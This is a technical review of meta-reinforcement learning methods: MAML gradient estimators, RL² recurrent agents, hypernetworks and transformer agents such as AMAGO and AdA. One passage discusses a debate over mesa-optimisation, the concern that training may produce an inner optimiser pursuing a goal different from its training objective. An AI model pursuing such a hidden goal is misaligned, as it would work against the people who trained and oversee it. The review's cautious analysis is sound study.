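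The original MAML code left it out by accident. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) traced the mistake to how programmers usually compute policy gradients with deep learning software. They write down a surrogate, the return times the log-probability of the actions, whose derivative is the policy gradient. The software treats the sampled episodes and returns as fixed. The first derivative is still correct, but the second omits the effect of θ on which episodes occur.

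The doors show how large the error can be. In a task with one step per episode, the true Hessian is the average of

R · (∇log π · ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π)

where R is the return. The first term comes from the changing odds of each episode and the second from differentiating with the episodes held fixed. For the paying door's logit under the uniform policy, the terms average 9/64 and −3/64, so the correct second derivative is 6/64. Differentiating the surrogate twice gives −3/64, which has the wrong sign. With a step size of 8, the matching entry in the bracket I + α∇²J comes out as 0.625 when it should be 1.75.

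Stadie and colleagues restored the credit directly, in a method they called E-MAML. They treated the first batch as random and applied the product rule to the expected return after adaptation. With τ′ for an episode of the adapted policy, this gives

∇_θ E[R(τ′)] = E[ R(τ′) · ∇_θ log π_φ(τ′) + R(τ′) · ∇_θ log π_θ(D) ]

MAML computes the first term. The second term makes the early episodes more probable if the return after the update was high, regardless of their own return.

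Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid in which the colours and effects of the tiles change from task to task. In one world, orange squares may give a reward, brown squares kill the agent and purple squares make it slide. On 64 unseen worlds, E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million steps of training. MAML reached a similar final score but took much longer. E-MAML also did better than MAML in a set of 20 × 20 mazes. Stadie and colleagues had expected the extra term in E-MAML to encourage exploration, but they leave open whether the results show that it did.

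E-MAML's credit is crude. If 20 early episodes precede a good result, all 20 get the same credit, including any that pushed the weights the wrong way. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, preferred to differentiate the expected update, as the original theory of MAML intended. An early episode τ then receives credit according to the dot product of two gradients, its own contribution to the inner step and the gradient that would improve the adapted policy:

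α · ∇log π_θ(τ) · [ R(τ)∇log π_θ(τ) · R(τ′)∇log π_φ(τ′) ]

Episodes that moved the weights in a helpful direction become more probable, and those that moved them in a harmful one become less so.

Foerster and colleagues' DiCE estimator estimates this version correctly on average. It multiplies each reward by exp(ℓ − stop(ℓ)), where ℓ is the log-probability of the actions that led to the reward and "stop" makes the software treat its argument as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so the reward doesn't change. But the factor's derivative is the gradient of ℓ, so each differentiation restores the term that the surrogate loses.

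However, DiCE's gradient estimates are noisy. In episodes with many steps, the Hessian has another part that describes how a change in the policy alters the value of later decisions. Estimating this part requires three nested sums along the episode. Rothfuss and colleagues drop it and accept the resulting bias. Their full algorithm, ProMP, combines the simplified estimator with an outer loop based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips large changes to the policy so that several updates can safely use the same data. In the objective given in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a penalty also keeps the initial policy close to the one that collected the episodes. Rothfuss and colleagues report that ProMP consistently needed less data and time than earlier methods and reached higher final returns, while DiCE's noisy gradients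 led to poor learning.

| Estimator | How it credits the first batch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAML code | Not at all | Ignores the value of informative data |
| E-MAML | Gives every early episode the full later return | High variance |
| DiCE | Weighs each early episode by the effect of its gradient | High variance in long episodes |
| ProMP | As DiCE, without the part about later decisions | Some bias |

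*Loaded DiCE* (2019) addresses the noise differently, by allowing a critic (a learned estimate of future reward) in place of the complete sampled returns that the original DiCE needs. The designer can then choose how much bias to accept in exchange for lower variance.

### Which gradient is the right one?

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, questioned the premise behind DiCE and ProMP. An agent that adapts on 20 episodes takes a step based on those episodes, not the expected step. The supposedly faulty code computes exactly the derivative of that step with the data held fixed, and adding an estimate of the expected Hessian introduces a bias. On this view, the second derivative was correct, and the original code lacked only a sampling term like E-MAML's.

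They also found that a larger first batch makes the inner step more reliable but the sampling term noisier. The term multiplies the later return by the gradient of the batch's log-probability, which is a sum over all its episodes. Giving the term less weight reduces the noise but introduces bias. Implementations of E-MAML do something similar by dividing the term by the batch size, although the E-MAML paper gives no reason for it.

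The two positions are closer than they seem. One episode out of 20 moves the adapted weights only slightly, and the effect of such a small change on the later return is approximately the dot product in ProMP's formula. DiCE's extra term is therefore a lower-variance substitute for the sampling term, and an estimator with both would count the same effect twice. Beck and colleagues, summarising analyses by Tang and others and by Liu and others, similarly report that estimators of the DiCE family are biased, but that their variance grows less with the size of the first batch, which can make them better than either the naive estimator or the unbiased one.

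The distinction matters more when the inner step is noisier. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026), which studies many learners that share an initial policy, analyses the bias that comes from training with sampled steps when the objective assumes exact ones. The sampled step is correct on average, so errors in its direction cancel to first order, and the remaining bias depends on the step's variance. This is why estimating the gradient from 20 episodes in the four-door example came within 0.02 of the result for the exact gradient, while using a single episode fell far short.

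Longer inner loops make the meta-gradient harder to estimate. Software has to store every inner step to differentiate through it, so researchers often cut the calculation off after a few steps. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured the effect of this shortcut on a small problem, using batches of 2,048 meta-gradients and a 40-step calculation as the reference. Including more steps reduced the bias but increased the variance. Vuorio and colleagues found that the sampling term didn't always reduce the bias of a shortened calculation, but led training to better solutions. None of the estimators they compared was good enough to train complex inner loops over long horizons.

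### Cheaper outer loops

The simplest way to reduce MAML's computation is to drop the Hessian. First-order MAML computes the policy gradient at the adapted weights φ and applies it directly to θ. Finn and colleagues tested this approximation on MiniImagenet, an image classification benchmark. With one example per class, it scored 48.07%, compared with 48.70% for full MAML. With five, it scored 63.15%, compared with 63.11%. Skipping the second derivatives made network computation about a third faster.

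Part of their explanation is that networks of this type are almost linear in small regions, so their second derivatives are close to zero. That argument has limits in RL. In the doors example, the logits are the weights themselves, so no network adds curvature, but the second derivative is still 6/64, which nearly doubles an entry of the bracket when the step size is 8. *Directed-MAML* (2025) presents the first-order version for RL as a way to save computation, and Hoppmann and Scholz point out that it has no guarantee of global convergence.

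Implicit MAML keeps the second derivatives but doesn't differentiate through the steps of the inner loop. It adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖², which ties the adapted weights to the initial ones, and assumes that the inner loop has reached the optimum of this penalised problem. The meta-gradient then depends only on the end point. According to *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026), this keeps memory use constant however long the calculation runs. But the method must approximately solve a system of linear equations for every task, and the approximation errors make it less stable than the first-order and shortened versions.

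Evolution strategies avoid the meta-gradient calculation. They add random noise to the meta-parameters, run the complete inner loop with each noisy copy, and move towards the copies that ended with higher returns. Because they score the inner loop as a whole, they automatically include the effect of the first policy's data. However, the number of samples they need grows with the number of parameters. Vuorio and colleagues found a point beyond which the sampling-corrected meta-gradient was noisier than the estimate from evolution strategies.

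Another way to make meta-training more efficient is to change what the outer loop learns from. In *Guided Meta-Policy Search*, Mendonca, Gupta and colleagues (2019) argue that meta-RL algorithms need too much on-policy experience during training to be practical for many applications. One alternative is to train a separate expert for each training task and have the adapted policy imitate it. Beck and colleagues warn that this doesn't directly teach the agent to explore. They also note that when tasks or inner-loop data are scarce, it can be better to take no inner steps during training, which amounts to ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

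### Changing fewer weights, or changing them differently

MAML's inner loop can change every weight, even though it has only a few noisy episodes to learn from. Several methods limit what it can change. CAVIA (Context Adaptation via Meta-learning) starts each task with a context vector of zeros, and its gradient steps change only that vector. All the network's weights are meta-parameters that stay fixed during the trial. Beck and colleagues say this may reduce overfitting when the tasks need only a little adaptation.

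The half-cheetah results show that the restriction can also fail. A context vector had ample room for the one bit needed to tell forwards from backwards, yet the version that Finn and colleagues tried learned nothing in three steps. Evidently, training may not find a solution even when the vector has room for it. Finn and colleagues suspected that the restriction made the outer loop's problem less flexible.

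*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) follows the same pattern as CAVIA but changes the signal for the inner loop. The inner loop's gradient steps adjust a vector q so that the model better predicts the outcomes of the agent's actions, and the outer loop trains both the shared weights and the initial value of q. This lets the agent learn from actions that bring no reward. With MAML's reward-based step and no baseline, reading the sign beside the four doors would give a zero return and so no update, whatever number was on the sign. However, the model could reduce its prediction error to zero by making every outcome look identical, without learning anything. For ambiguous tasks, the outer loop guards against this, because a q learned that way would not help the policy.

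ANIL, another restricted version, adapts only the network's last layer. The idea goes back to the MAML paper, which suggests that good initial weights may provide features that suit many tasks, so small changes near the output are enough. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar with a pretrained language model. For each new task, it takes a few gradient steps on stored data to fine-tune the layer that outputs actions and a small add-on to the model. Together, these two parts are at most 1% as large as the model.

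Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, offer some evidence about what MAML's initial weights contain. Their tasks involved generating sequences and had no rewards. In one family, each task was to repeat a pair of numbers, so [5, 42] produced "5 42 5 42 ...". They adapted one MAML-trained network separately to several pairs, then added and subtracted the resulting weights as vectors. The weights for [1, 5] plus those for [2, 6] minus those for [2, 5] gave a network that produced [1, 6], although it had never trained on that pair. This worked much more reliably than with networks that started from random or pretrained weights. MAML's starting point therefore seems to make similar differences between tasks correspond to similar changes in the weights. It is unknown whether the same holds for policies that learn from noisy rewards.

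Other methods learn how to take the step. The outer loop can train the step size, or one step size per weight, and it can also train a preconditioner, a matrix M that stretches or turns the gradient before the update:

φ_{j+1} = φ_j + α M ∇J(φ_j)

A useful matrix makes gradient steps longer in directions where tasks differ and shorter in directions where they agree. Some methods learn a distribution over initial weights, from which the agent can sample different policies to explore with. Others learn the loss function.

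*METTA* (2026) goes further than the original MAML by adapting during an episode. MAML has to finish a batch of episodes before it can change anything. METTA contains small memories made of "fast" weights, with learned starting values and step sizes. It updates them continuously during an episode and discards them when the episode ends, while PPO trains everything else in the outer loop.

### Adapting to unfamiliar tasks

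Supporters of gradient-based methods argue that the agent should keep learning even in a task unlike anything in training, because the inner loop is a real RL algorithm. Few other designs can match this claim. Rothfuss and colleagues say that if fast adaptation fails, the agent falls back on ordinary policy gradients. Beck and colleagues agree that MAML's inner loop converges to a locally optimal policy under the same conditions as the plain policy-gradient algorithm. In their example, a robot cook that has never seen a stove could still learn to use one, given enough data.

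The guarantee holds but is weak, because it only concerns what happens eventually. Beck and colleagues add that a single step with an estimated gradient can make a policy worse. The guarantee also doesn't cover speed, and meta-training can make learning slower. Suppose the reward was nearly always behind door 1 in training, so the initial policy opens that door 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. If a new task puts the reward behind door 3, the exact gradient for that door's logit is about 0.01, roughly a nineteenth of its value under a uniform policy. Without a baseline, an agent that learns from samples makes no progress until it opens door 3, which takes 100 episodes on average, compared with four for an untrained agent with a uniform policy.

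On an unfamiliar task, MAML still falls back on ordinary policy gradients, but its starting point may be much worse than a random one. Its performance outside the training distribution therefore has to be measured.

The same design makes MAML slow for a few-shot learning method, even on familiar tasks. Policy gradients are noisy and depend on the outcome of whole episodes, so the agent needs many episodes to take a reliable step. The published experiments used 20 or 40 per step. Beck and colleagues describe a robot that has to learn which objects in a kitchen are hot. A MAML agent may touch the stove several times while it estimates its gradient, before it learns to stop, whereas a network trained to react to its own history could learn to touch a hot surface at most once.

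## Recurrent networks that learn in their memory: RL²

To learn from a single mistake, an agent has to change its behaviour from one step to the next, without waiting for a batch of episodes. RL² does this with a recurrent neural network, which updates its memory at every step. Duan and colleagues chose the name because they use one RL algorithm to train a network that then acts as a second RL algorithm. Wang and colleagues called the same design deep meta-RL.

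### One round of training

At step t, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag d that equals 1 if the last step ended an episode and 0 otherwise. It then updates its memory h and chooses an action:

h_t = g_θ(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, d_{t−1})

a_t ∼ π_θ(a | h_t)

The flag distinguishes resets from ordinary moves. Without it, a robot returned to the kitchen door by a reset could mistake the jump for an effect of its last action. The memory carries over between episodes within a trial and returns to a fixed starting value when a new task begins.

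```
start with random weights θ
repeat:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw a task M from p(M)
        h = starting memory;  a, r, d = 0, 0, 0
        for each of H episodes:
            s = a fresh initial state of M
            until the episode ends:
                h = g_θ(h, s, a, r, d)
                draw action a from π_θ(· | h)
                take a in M, which gives r, the next s, and d
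    improve θ with an ordinary RL algorithm that treats
        each trial as one long episode
```

On a new task, the agent runs everything except the last instruction. Duan and colleagues used TRPO for that instruction, and Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains an estimate of future reward alongside the policy. With a plain policy gradient and no discounting, the outer loop follows

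∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) · (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + the last reward of the trial) ]

This formula contains no Hessian, because the inner loop takes no gradient steps. It also sums rewards across episode boundaries, so an action in the first episode gets credit for rewards it makes possible in the last. MAML's original code omitted this credit and E-MAML restored it, while RL² gets it from the ordinary policy gradient. The credit is noisy, though, because the later rewards also depend on every other action in the trial.

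### Four doors, four memory states

Behind the four doors, the network has to remember which doors were empty and, once it finds the reward, where the reward was. A complete record of the belief would take 15 memory states, one for each set of doors that could still hold the reward. A network that always searches in the same order needs only four:

| Memory state | Action | Next state after a reward | Next state after an empty door |
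|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open door 1 | A | B |
| B | Open door 2 | B | C |
| C | Open door 3 | C | D |
| D | Open door 4 | D | Cannot happen |

This small machine gets an average reward of 2.5 per trial, which is Bayes-optimal. Training can find it in stages. A network that opens doors at random averages 1, but its returns are higher in trials where it happens to reopen a rewarded door, so the policy gradient makes such repeats more likely. Always repeating a rewarded door raises the average to 1.95, and also never reopening an empty one raises it to 2.5.

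When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs of their bandit networks, performance fell to chance. The network also needs its last action as an input, because the random draw that picks an action from its output probabilities happens outside the network.

### A learned update rule

Since the weights θ stay fixed after training, all learning within a trial comes from the function g_θ. It combines the old memory with the latest experience to produce a new memory, just as Bayes' rule updates a belief and a gradient step updates MAML's weights. In this sense the outer loop has learned an update rule that helps the agent earn reward, unlike the update rule of a recurrent network with random weights.

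The learned rule can behave differently from the algorithm that produced it. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, two options paid with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p drifted during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others. The network got no signal of which kind of trial it was in. The researchers fitted its choices with a simple learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. The best-fitting fraction was larger in the fast-changing trials, which is sensible because old evidence goes out of date sooner there. The network also had lower regret than the simple learner with the best single fraction, 0.5.

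### Bandits and random MDPs

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits whose options, called arms, each gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with Thompson sampling, Gittins indices, and UCB1, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried. The scores are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

| Arms and pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
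|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² slightly beats the Gittins method in places. This is possible because Gittins indices are optimal for an endless discounted problem and the researchers had to approximate them. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² falls well behind. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched the method's performance. So the network had enough memory for a good strategy, but the outer RL algorithm had failed to find one.

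The random MDPs had 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. With 10 episodes per trial, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 138.1 for posterior sampling and 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. With 100 episodes, posterior sampling did better than RL², earning 1,939.5 to its 1,913.7. Each MDP has 450 free transition probabilities and 50 mean rewards, and ten episodes supply only 100 transitions, which is too few for an agent to identify the task accurately. Duan and colleagues think RL² did well in short trials because it learned to start exploiting sooner. The outer loop's problem becomes harder to solve as trials get longer.

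### Mazes

In the third test, the agent saw a maze through a first-person camera and had to find a target. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 new ones. Its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen in the first. In mazes almost twice as wide, a size it had not trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The agent did not improve further after the second episode in either size, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

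### Exploiting structure in the tasks

Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with a pattern to exploit. In their correlated bandits, the two arms' probabilities of reward always added up to 1, so a loss on the left arm was evidence for the right one. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well on them as the Gittins method, and better than networks trained on independent arms. Some of what the networks learned carried over to harder problems. Networks trained on probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 did at least as well on 0.4 and 0.6 as networks trained on 0.4 and 0.6.

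Another of their bandits resembles the example of the sign beside the four doors. One of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm paid 5. In a trial of five pulls, starting with the informative arm earns 20.55 on average, while searching among the ten earns 11. The network learned to pull the informative arm once and then pull the best arm, whereas Thompson sampling searched among the ten even with the correct prior.

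The two-step task, which Wang and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience, is meant to test whether a learner plans. The first action leads to room X 75% of the time and otherwise to room Y, and the second action does the opposite. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes from trial to trial. An agent might take the second action, land in room X by chance and get a reward. A learner that just repeats rewarded actions would take the second action again. A learner that uses a model of the transitions would assign a 90% probability to X being the better room, so it would switch to the first action, which usually leads there.

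The network switched, even though it was trained with a model-free algorithm, which doesn't learn or use a model of transitions. But Wang and colleagues doubt that the network was planning. The transition probabilities never changed, so the network could have learned to associate "room X is good" directly with the first action.

### Comparing the memory with a Bayesian belief

Mikulik and colleagues studied what such networks compute. They trained ten networks on each of ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits, all 20 steps long and with known Bayes-optimal solutions. They compared each network's behaviour with that of the Bayes-optimal agent. They also gave both the same history and trained a small translator to convert the internal state of one into that of the other. If both do the same computation, the translated state should lead to the same output as the original.

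Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. A Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter, but a network may be in a different state after each sequence. A translator can map both network states to the agent's single state, but in the reverse direction it can't determine which of the two to produce.

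In the bandit problems, the translator could often recover the Bayesian state from an untrained network about as well as from a trained one. A large random network maps almost every history to a different memory state, so its memory contains the information even though the network doesn't act on it. Reading a belief out of the memory is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use one, and the matching outputs are much better evidence. However, the result covers small problems in which the network could represent the optimal policy and training found it. Mikulik and colleagues say that either condition may fail in complex tasks.

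### The prefrontal cortex hypothesis

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that brains use the same arrangement. On the standard account, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, which adjusts the connections between neurons. Their hypothesis is that this slow process trains the prefrontal cortex, whose ongoing activity then works as a second, faster learning algorithm. In their simulation of a gambling task, a network with frozen weights learned faster when the odds were volatile, as human players do. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training. The simulations were designed to match the brain data only qualitatively, so they show little more than that the idea is workable. Animal experiments have since given the hypothesis better support.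 Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, found that mice needed changes to the connections in one prefrontal region to improve at a task over many sessions, but not to learn from choice to choice once they had mastered it, as the hypothesis predicts. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, also found that meta-learning reshapes prefrontal activity, though they didn't directly examine the connections.

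### Does the inner algorithm emerge "spontaneously"?

Matt Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind this work, said in an interview that the second learning algorithm emerged "out of thin air". Adam Scholl's LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) reported that this had surprised the researchers, who concluded that three things are enough to produce it: a system with memory, an RL algorithm that trains its weights, and a series of similar inputs. Scholl saw a fairly clear case of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser. This worries safety researchers because the inner optimiser might pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. If such systems appear whenever these three common conditions hold, they may be hard to avoid.

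Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the result is "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that, as in any POMDP, the optimal policy depends on the agent's history and therefore learns, so anyone who expects RL to find good policies should expect it to find one that learns. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed that the result was not new and added that it does not show anything about the network's internal structure. Scholl later edited the post to note that both disagreed.

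Shah's argument is convincing as far as behaviour goes. The training setup selects for learning within the trial because the task changes from trial to trial, the reward is an input, the memory persists, and the score covers the whole trial. But the three conditions are not quite enough, since the task also has to be hidden from the agent. An agent that is told the number of the rewarded door can have a memory, train with RL and face a series of similar tasks, but its best policy is to open that door and ignore its memory. "Spontaneous" is accurate only in the sense that nobody wrote the update rule.

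Good performance can't show whether the inner algorithm is an optimiser. The four-state machine learns as well as any agent can, but it is a lookup table and never compares possible plans. Mikulik and colleagues' networks tracked something close to the Bayesian state, which is more than a crude rule of thumb, but this doesn't show that they searched over actions. RL² is good evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm, but only weak evidence that it produces a planner with goals of its own.

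### Long trials, unstable training and narrow rules

Training the memory requires computing how an early memory state affects a much later action. That effect is a product with one factor for every step in between. If each factor is 0.99, the product after 500 steps is about 0.007, so the early step hardly influences training. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each factor is 1.01, the product is about 145 and the updates become erratic. Duan and colleagues used gated recurrent units, and Wang and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM). Both have gates that let the network carry information forward almost unchanged, which reduces the problem without removing it. Transformers can avoid it by accessing any earlier step directly.

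Besides vanishing gradients, an unclear training signal can make a recurrent network fail in long trials. In the bandit with 500 pulls, the same network learned a good strategy when it had an expert to copy. Without one, the signal was unclear because one exploratory pull has only a small effect on a total of several hundred noisy rewards.

Training is also unreliable. In a task that Wang and colleagues adapted from a classic experiment on monkeys, the agent sees two unfamiliar images, one of which always brings a reward. A perfect agent guesses once and is right from then on. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this level with a two-layer LSTM and 26% with a single layer. Their bandit results are averages over the best five of 100 randomly chosen settings, so they show how the method can perform when tuning goes well.

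The third weakness is that a network that learns to exploit patterns in its training tasks can do badly when those patterns are absent. Networks trained on correlated arms did worse on independent ones, where a loss on the left arm gives no information about the right one. The four-state machine is even more brittle, because if the right door gave a reward only half the time, the machine could leave it after one unlucky episode and never go back. It also has no gradient step to fall back on, as MAML does. A perfectly trained agent would have the same problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty they face, whereas people tend to be wary when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper changes the meta-training so that agents become sensitive to gaps in their knowledge.

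### Hypernetworks

A change of architecture makes recurrent agents easier to train. In standard RL², the layers that choose the action have the same weights in every task, and the memory is simply their input. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. In a recurrent hypernetwork, the memory h determines the weights φ of a small policy network, which then receives the current state directly:

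φ_t = W f(h_t) + b

a_t ∼ π_{φ_t}(a | s_t)

Here f is any earlier layers of the hypernetwork, and W and b are the parameters of its last layer. The hypernetwork can therefore give a robot nearly separate policies for running forwards in one task and backwards in another, while still sharing what the two have in common.

The hypernetwork is hard to train because it has to produce so many numbers. A single policy layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs has 32,896 weights and biases, and if the hypernetwork's initial values are badly chosen, the policy changes erratically whenever the memory does. *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, 2022) found that standard initialisations perform poorly and proposed setting W to zero and b to ordinary starting weights for a policy. Every history then produces the same sensible policy at the start of training, and the policy gradually comes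 to depend on the agent's experience as W moves away from zero.

In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that plain recurrent networks failed on some problems that recurrent hypernetworks learned well. Part of the reason is that the current state reaches the plain network's policy only through the memory, which has to change sharply with every new state while also storing slow-changing facts about the task. Giving the policy the state directly as well helped considerably. But this change matched the hypernetwork on only two of the problems compared and did worse on the rest, so generating the policy's weights with a hypernetwork has a separate benefit.

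Beck and colleagues also measured how strongly the agent's output responds to small changes in its summary of the past. On a simulated walking problem, the plain network and a hypernetwork with standard initialisation performed worst and were the most sensitive. The plain network's sensitivity rose during training, while the well-initialised hypernetwork's started low and fell further. They suspect that low sensitivity keeps training stable, but they measured it on only one problem and call the analysis preliminary.

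## Transformers that learn from long histories

A recurrent network must fold each event into its memory as it happens, before it is clear whether the event will matter. A transformer keeps a record of every step and searches it when the agent acts. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) describes this as turning recall into a retrieval problem. An event from 500 steps ago is then as easy to reach as the latest one, but each action requires searching the whole record, so the computation per action grows with the length of the history.

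### How attention searches the past

The search uses an operation called attention. For each past step i, the network computes a key k_i and a value v_i, two vectors that depend on what happened at that step. For the current step, it computes a query q. It compares the query with every key and outputs a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q · k_i / √D) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √D)

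In the four-door example, training could produce a query that matches the keys of rewarded steps. Suppose the score q · k / √D, where D is the number of entries in each vector, is 5 for a rewarded step and 0 for any other. After two empty doors and a success, the successful step gets 99% of the weight. The output is almost exactly that step's value, which can contain the number of the door.

The same score is too low in a long history. If only one step among 500 is rewarded, it gets just 23% of the weight, and its score has to rise to 10 before it gets 98%. Precise recall over long histories needs large scores, but Grigsby and colleagues found that these can destabilise training, and they had to change the transformer's architecture to limit them. Their agent then solved a maze in which a cue at the first step determines the right turn at the last, with up to 10,000 steps in between, the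 length at which they ran out of GPU memory.

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the history's length, whereas a recurrent network updates its memory once per step. With attention, a trial of five episodes with 500 steps each needs about 3.1 million comparisons between steps, and a trial twice as long needs 12.5 million. Many transformer agents therefore keep only a window of recent steps and lose everything older.

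Researchers now call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from the transitions in its context while its weights stay fixed. Grigsby and colleagues use the term informally for descendants of RL², but others also apply it to models that learn by imitation. The transformer's stored keys and values serve as its memory, as the recurrent state does in RL². What the inner loop can learn depends on the outer loop's training signal, which may be the return over a whole trial, the actions of another learning algorithm, or the optimal action.

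### Training on the return: AMAGO

The most direct approach keeps the RL² objective and replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. It needs tasks in which the agent can act, but no demonstrations, so a teacher's performance doesn't limit what it can learn. At best, it learns the Bayes-optimal inner algorithm.

But long trials are hard to train on. Grigsby and colleagues note that instability had limited nearly all earlier methods of this type to discount factors of 0.99 or less. At 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, so the agent has little reason to explore for the sake of later episodes. AMAGO usually acts with a factor of at least 0.999, and at 0.999 the same reward keeps 61%. It trains on many discount factors at once, so that some are likely to give a useful signal at any stage of training.

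AMAGO also learns off-policy, reusing stored trajectories from earlier versions of its policy. Other off-policy agents usually have separate sequence models for the policy and for the critic that estimates future reward. AMAGO trains both on top of one shared transformer, which makes long contexts practical.

Grigsby and colleagues tuned AMAGO on one environment from POPGym, a collection of memory tests, and used the same settings on 38 others. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest baseline scores in each environment, AMAGO averaged 0.95. In nine environments that depend heavily on recall, it scored 0.999, while a recurrent baseline scored 0.19. A simple version with a shared transformer but without AMAGO's other changes collapsed in nine of the 39 environments, so attention alone doesn't explain the result. On a sample of robot-arm tasks, a longer context slightly lowered success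 on new tasks, possibly because the agent overfitted to a small set of training tasks.

Stored trajectories can also help when rewards are rare. If an agent is told to reach three places in a maze and reaches only the first, AMAGO can replace the other two with places the agent happened to visit. The failed run then becomes a successful example of a different instruction. The agent needed this relabelling to learn in a 30 × 30 maze, but learned without it in a 15 × 15 maze.

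### AdA: a very large space of tasks

The largest demonstration of this approach is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a landscape, objects, a goal, sometimes other players, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close to each other. The task can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent may have to experiment to find out how to make what it needs, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needed. The rules and landscapes allow more than 10^40 tasks.

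An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, and a training trial consists of one to six episodes of the same task. (Bauer and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) AdA's RL algorithm also trains it to predict rewards, values and its own policy a few steps ahead.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so Bauer and colleagues tested two ways to select tasks. One compares the agent with a policy that does nothing, and accepts a task only if the two scores meet certain conditions. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the tasks on which it estimates that the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A new task replaces an archived one if its estimated shortfall is larger. The estimate uses only the last episode of the trial, because poor play in the first episode may just reflect necessary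 exploration. Both methods worked much better than random selection, and prioritised level replay worked best, especially in trials with many episodes. The selected tasks became more complex as training went on, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

A transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch, so Bauer and colleagues used distillation. For the first four billion steps, the large model also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained teacher. It then overtook the small model. Distillation helped even when the student was the same size as its teacher and the teacher's experience counted toward the student's training total. Bauer and colleagues suspect that early RL training leaves a network with poor internal representations, and that a new student can avoid them.

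The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. On 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, it improved on more than 80% of them when given more episodes. It also did as well in its first episode as an agent trained only on single-episode trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its initial performance.

### What AdA's scale contributed

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the transformer from 6 to 265 million parameters. Scores rose steadily with size, and the increase was steeper when the agent had more episodes, so the extra capacity helped adaptation more than first attempts. The gains were largest on the tasks where the agent did worst. But larger models need more computation to run, and the largest was not always the best choice for a fixed amount of computation.

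A longer memory helped similarly, even when a shorter one could already hold the whole trial. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention over its past states recovered most of the transformer's advantage. Each of these comparisons used one training run per setting, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the small differences they saw between runs.

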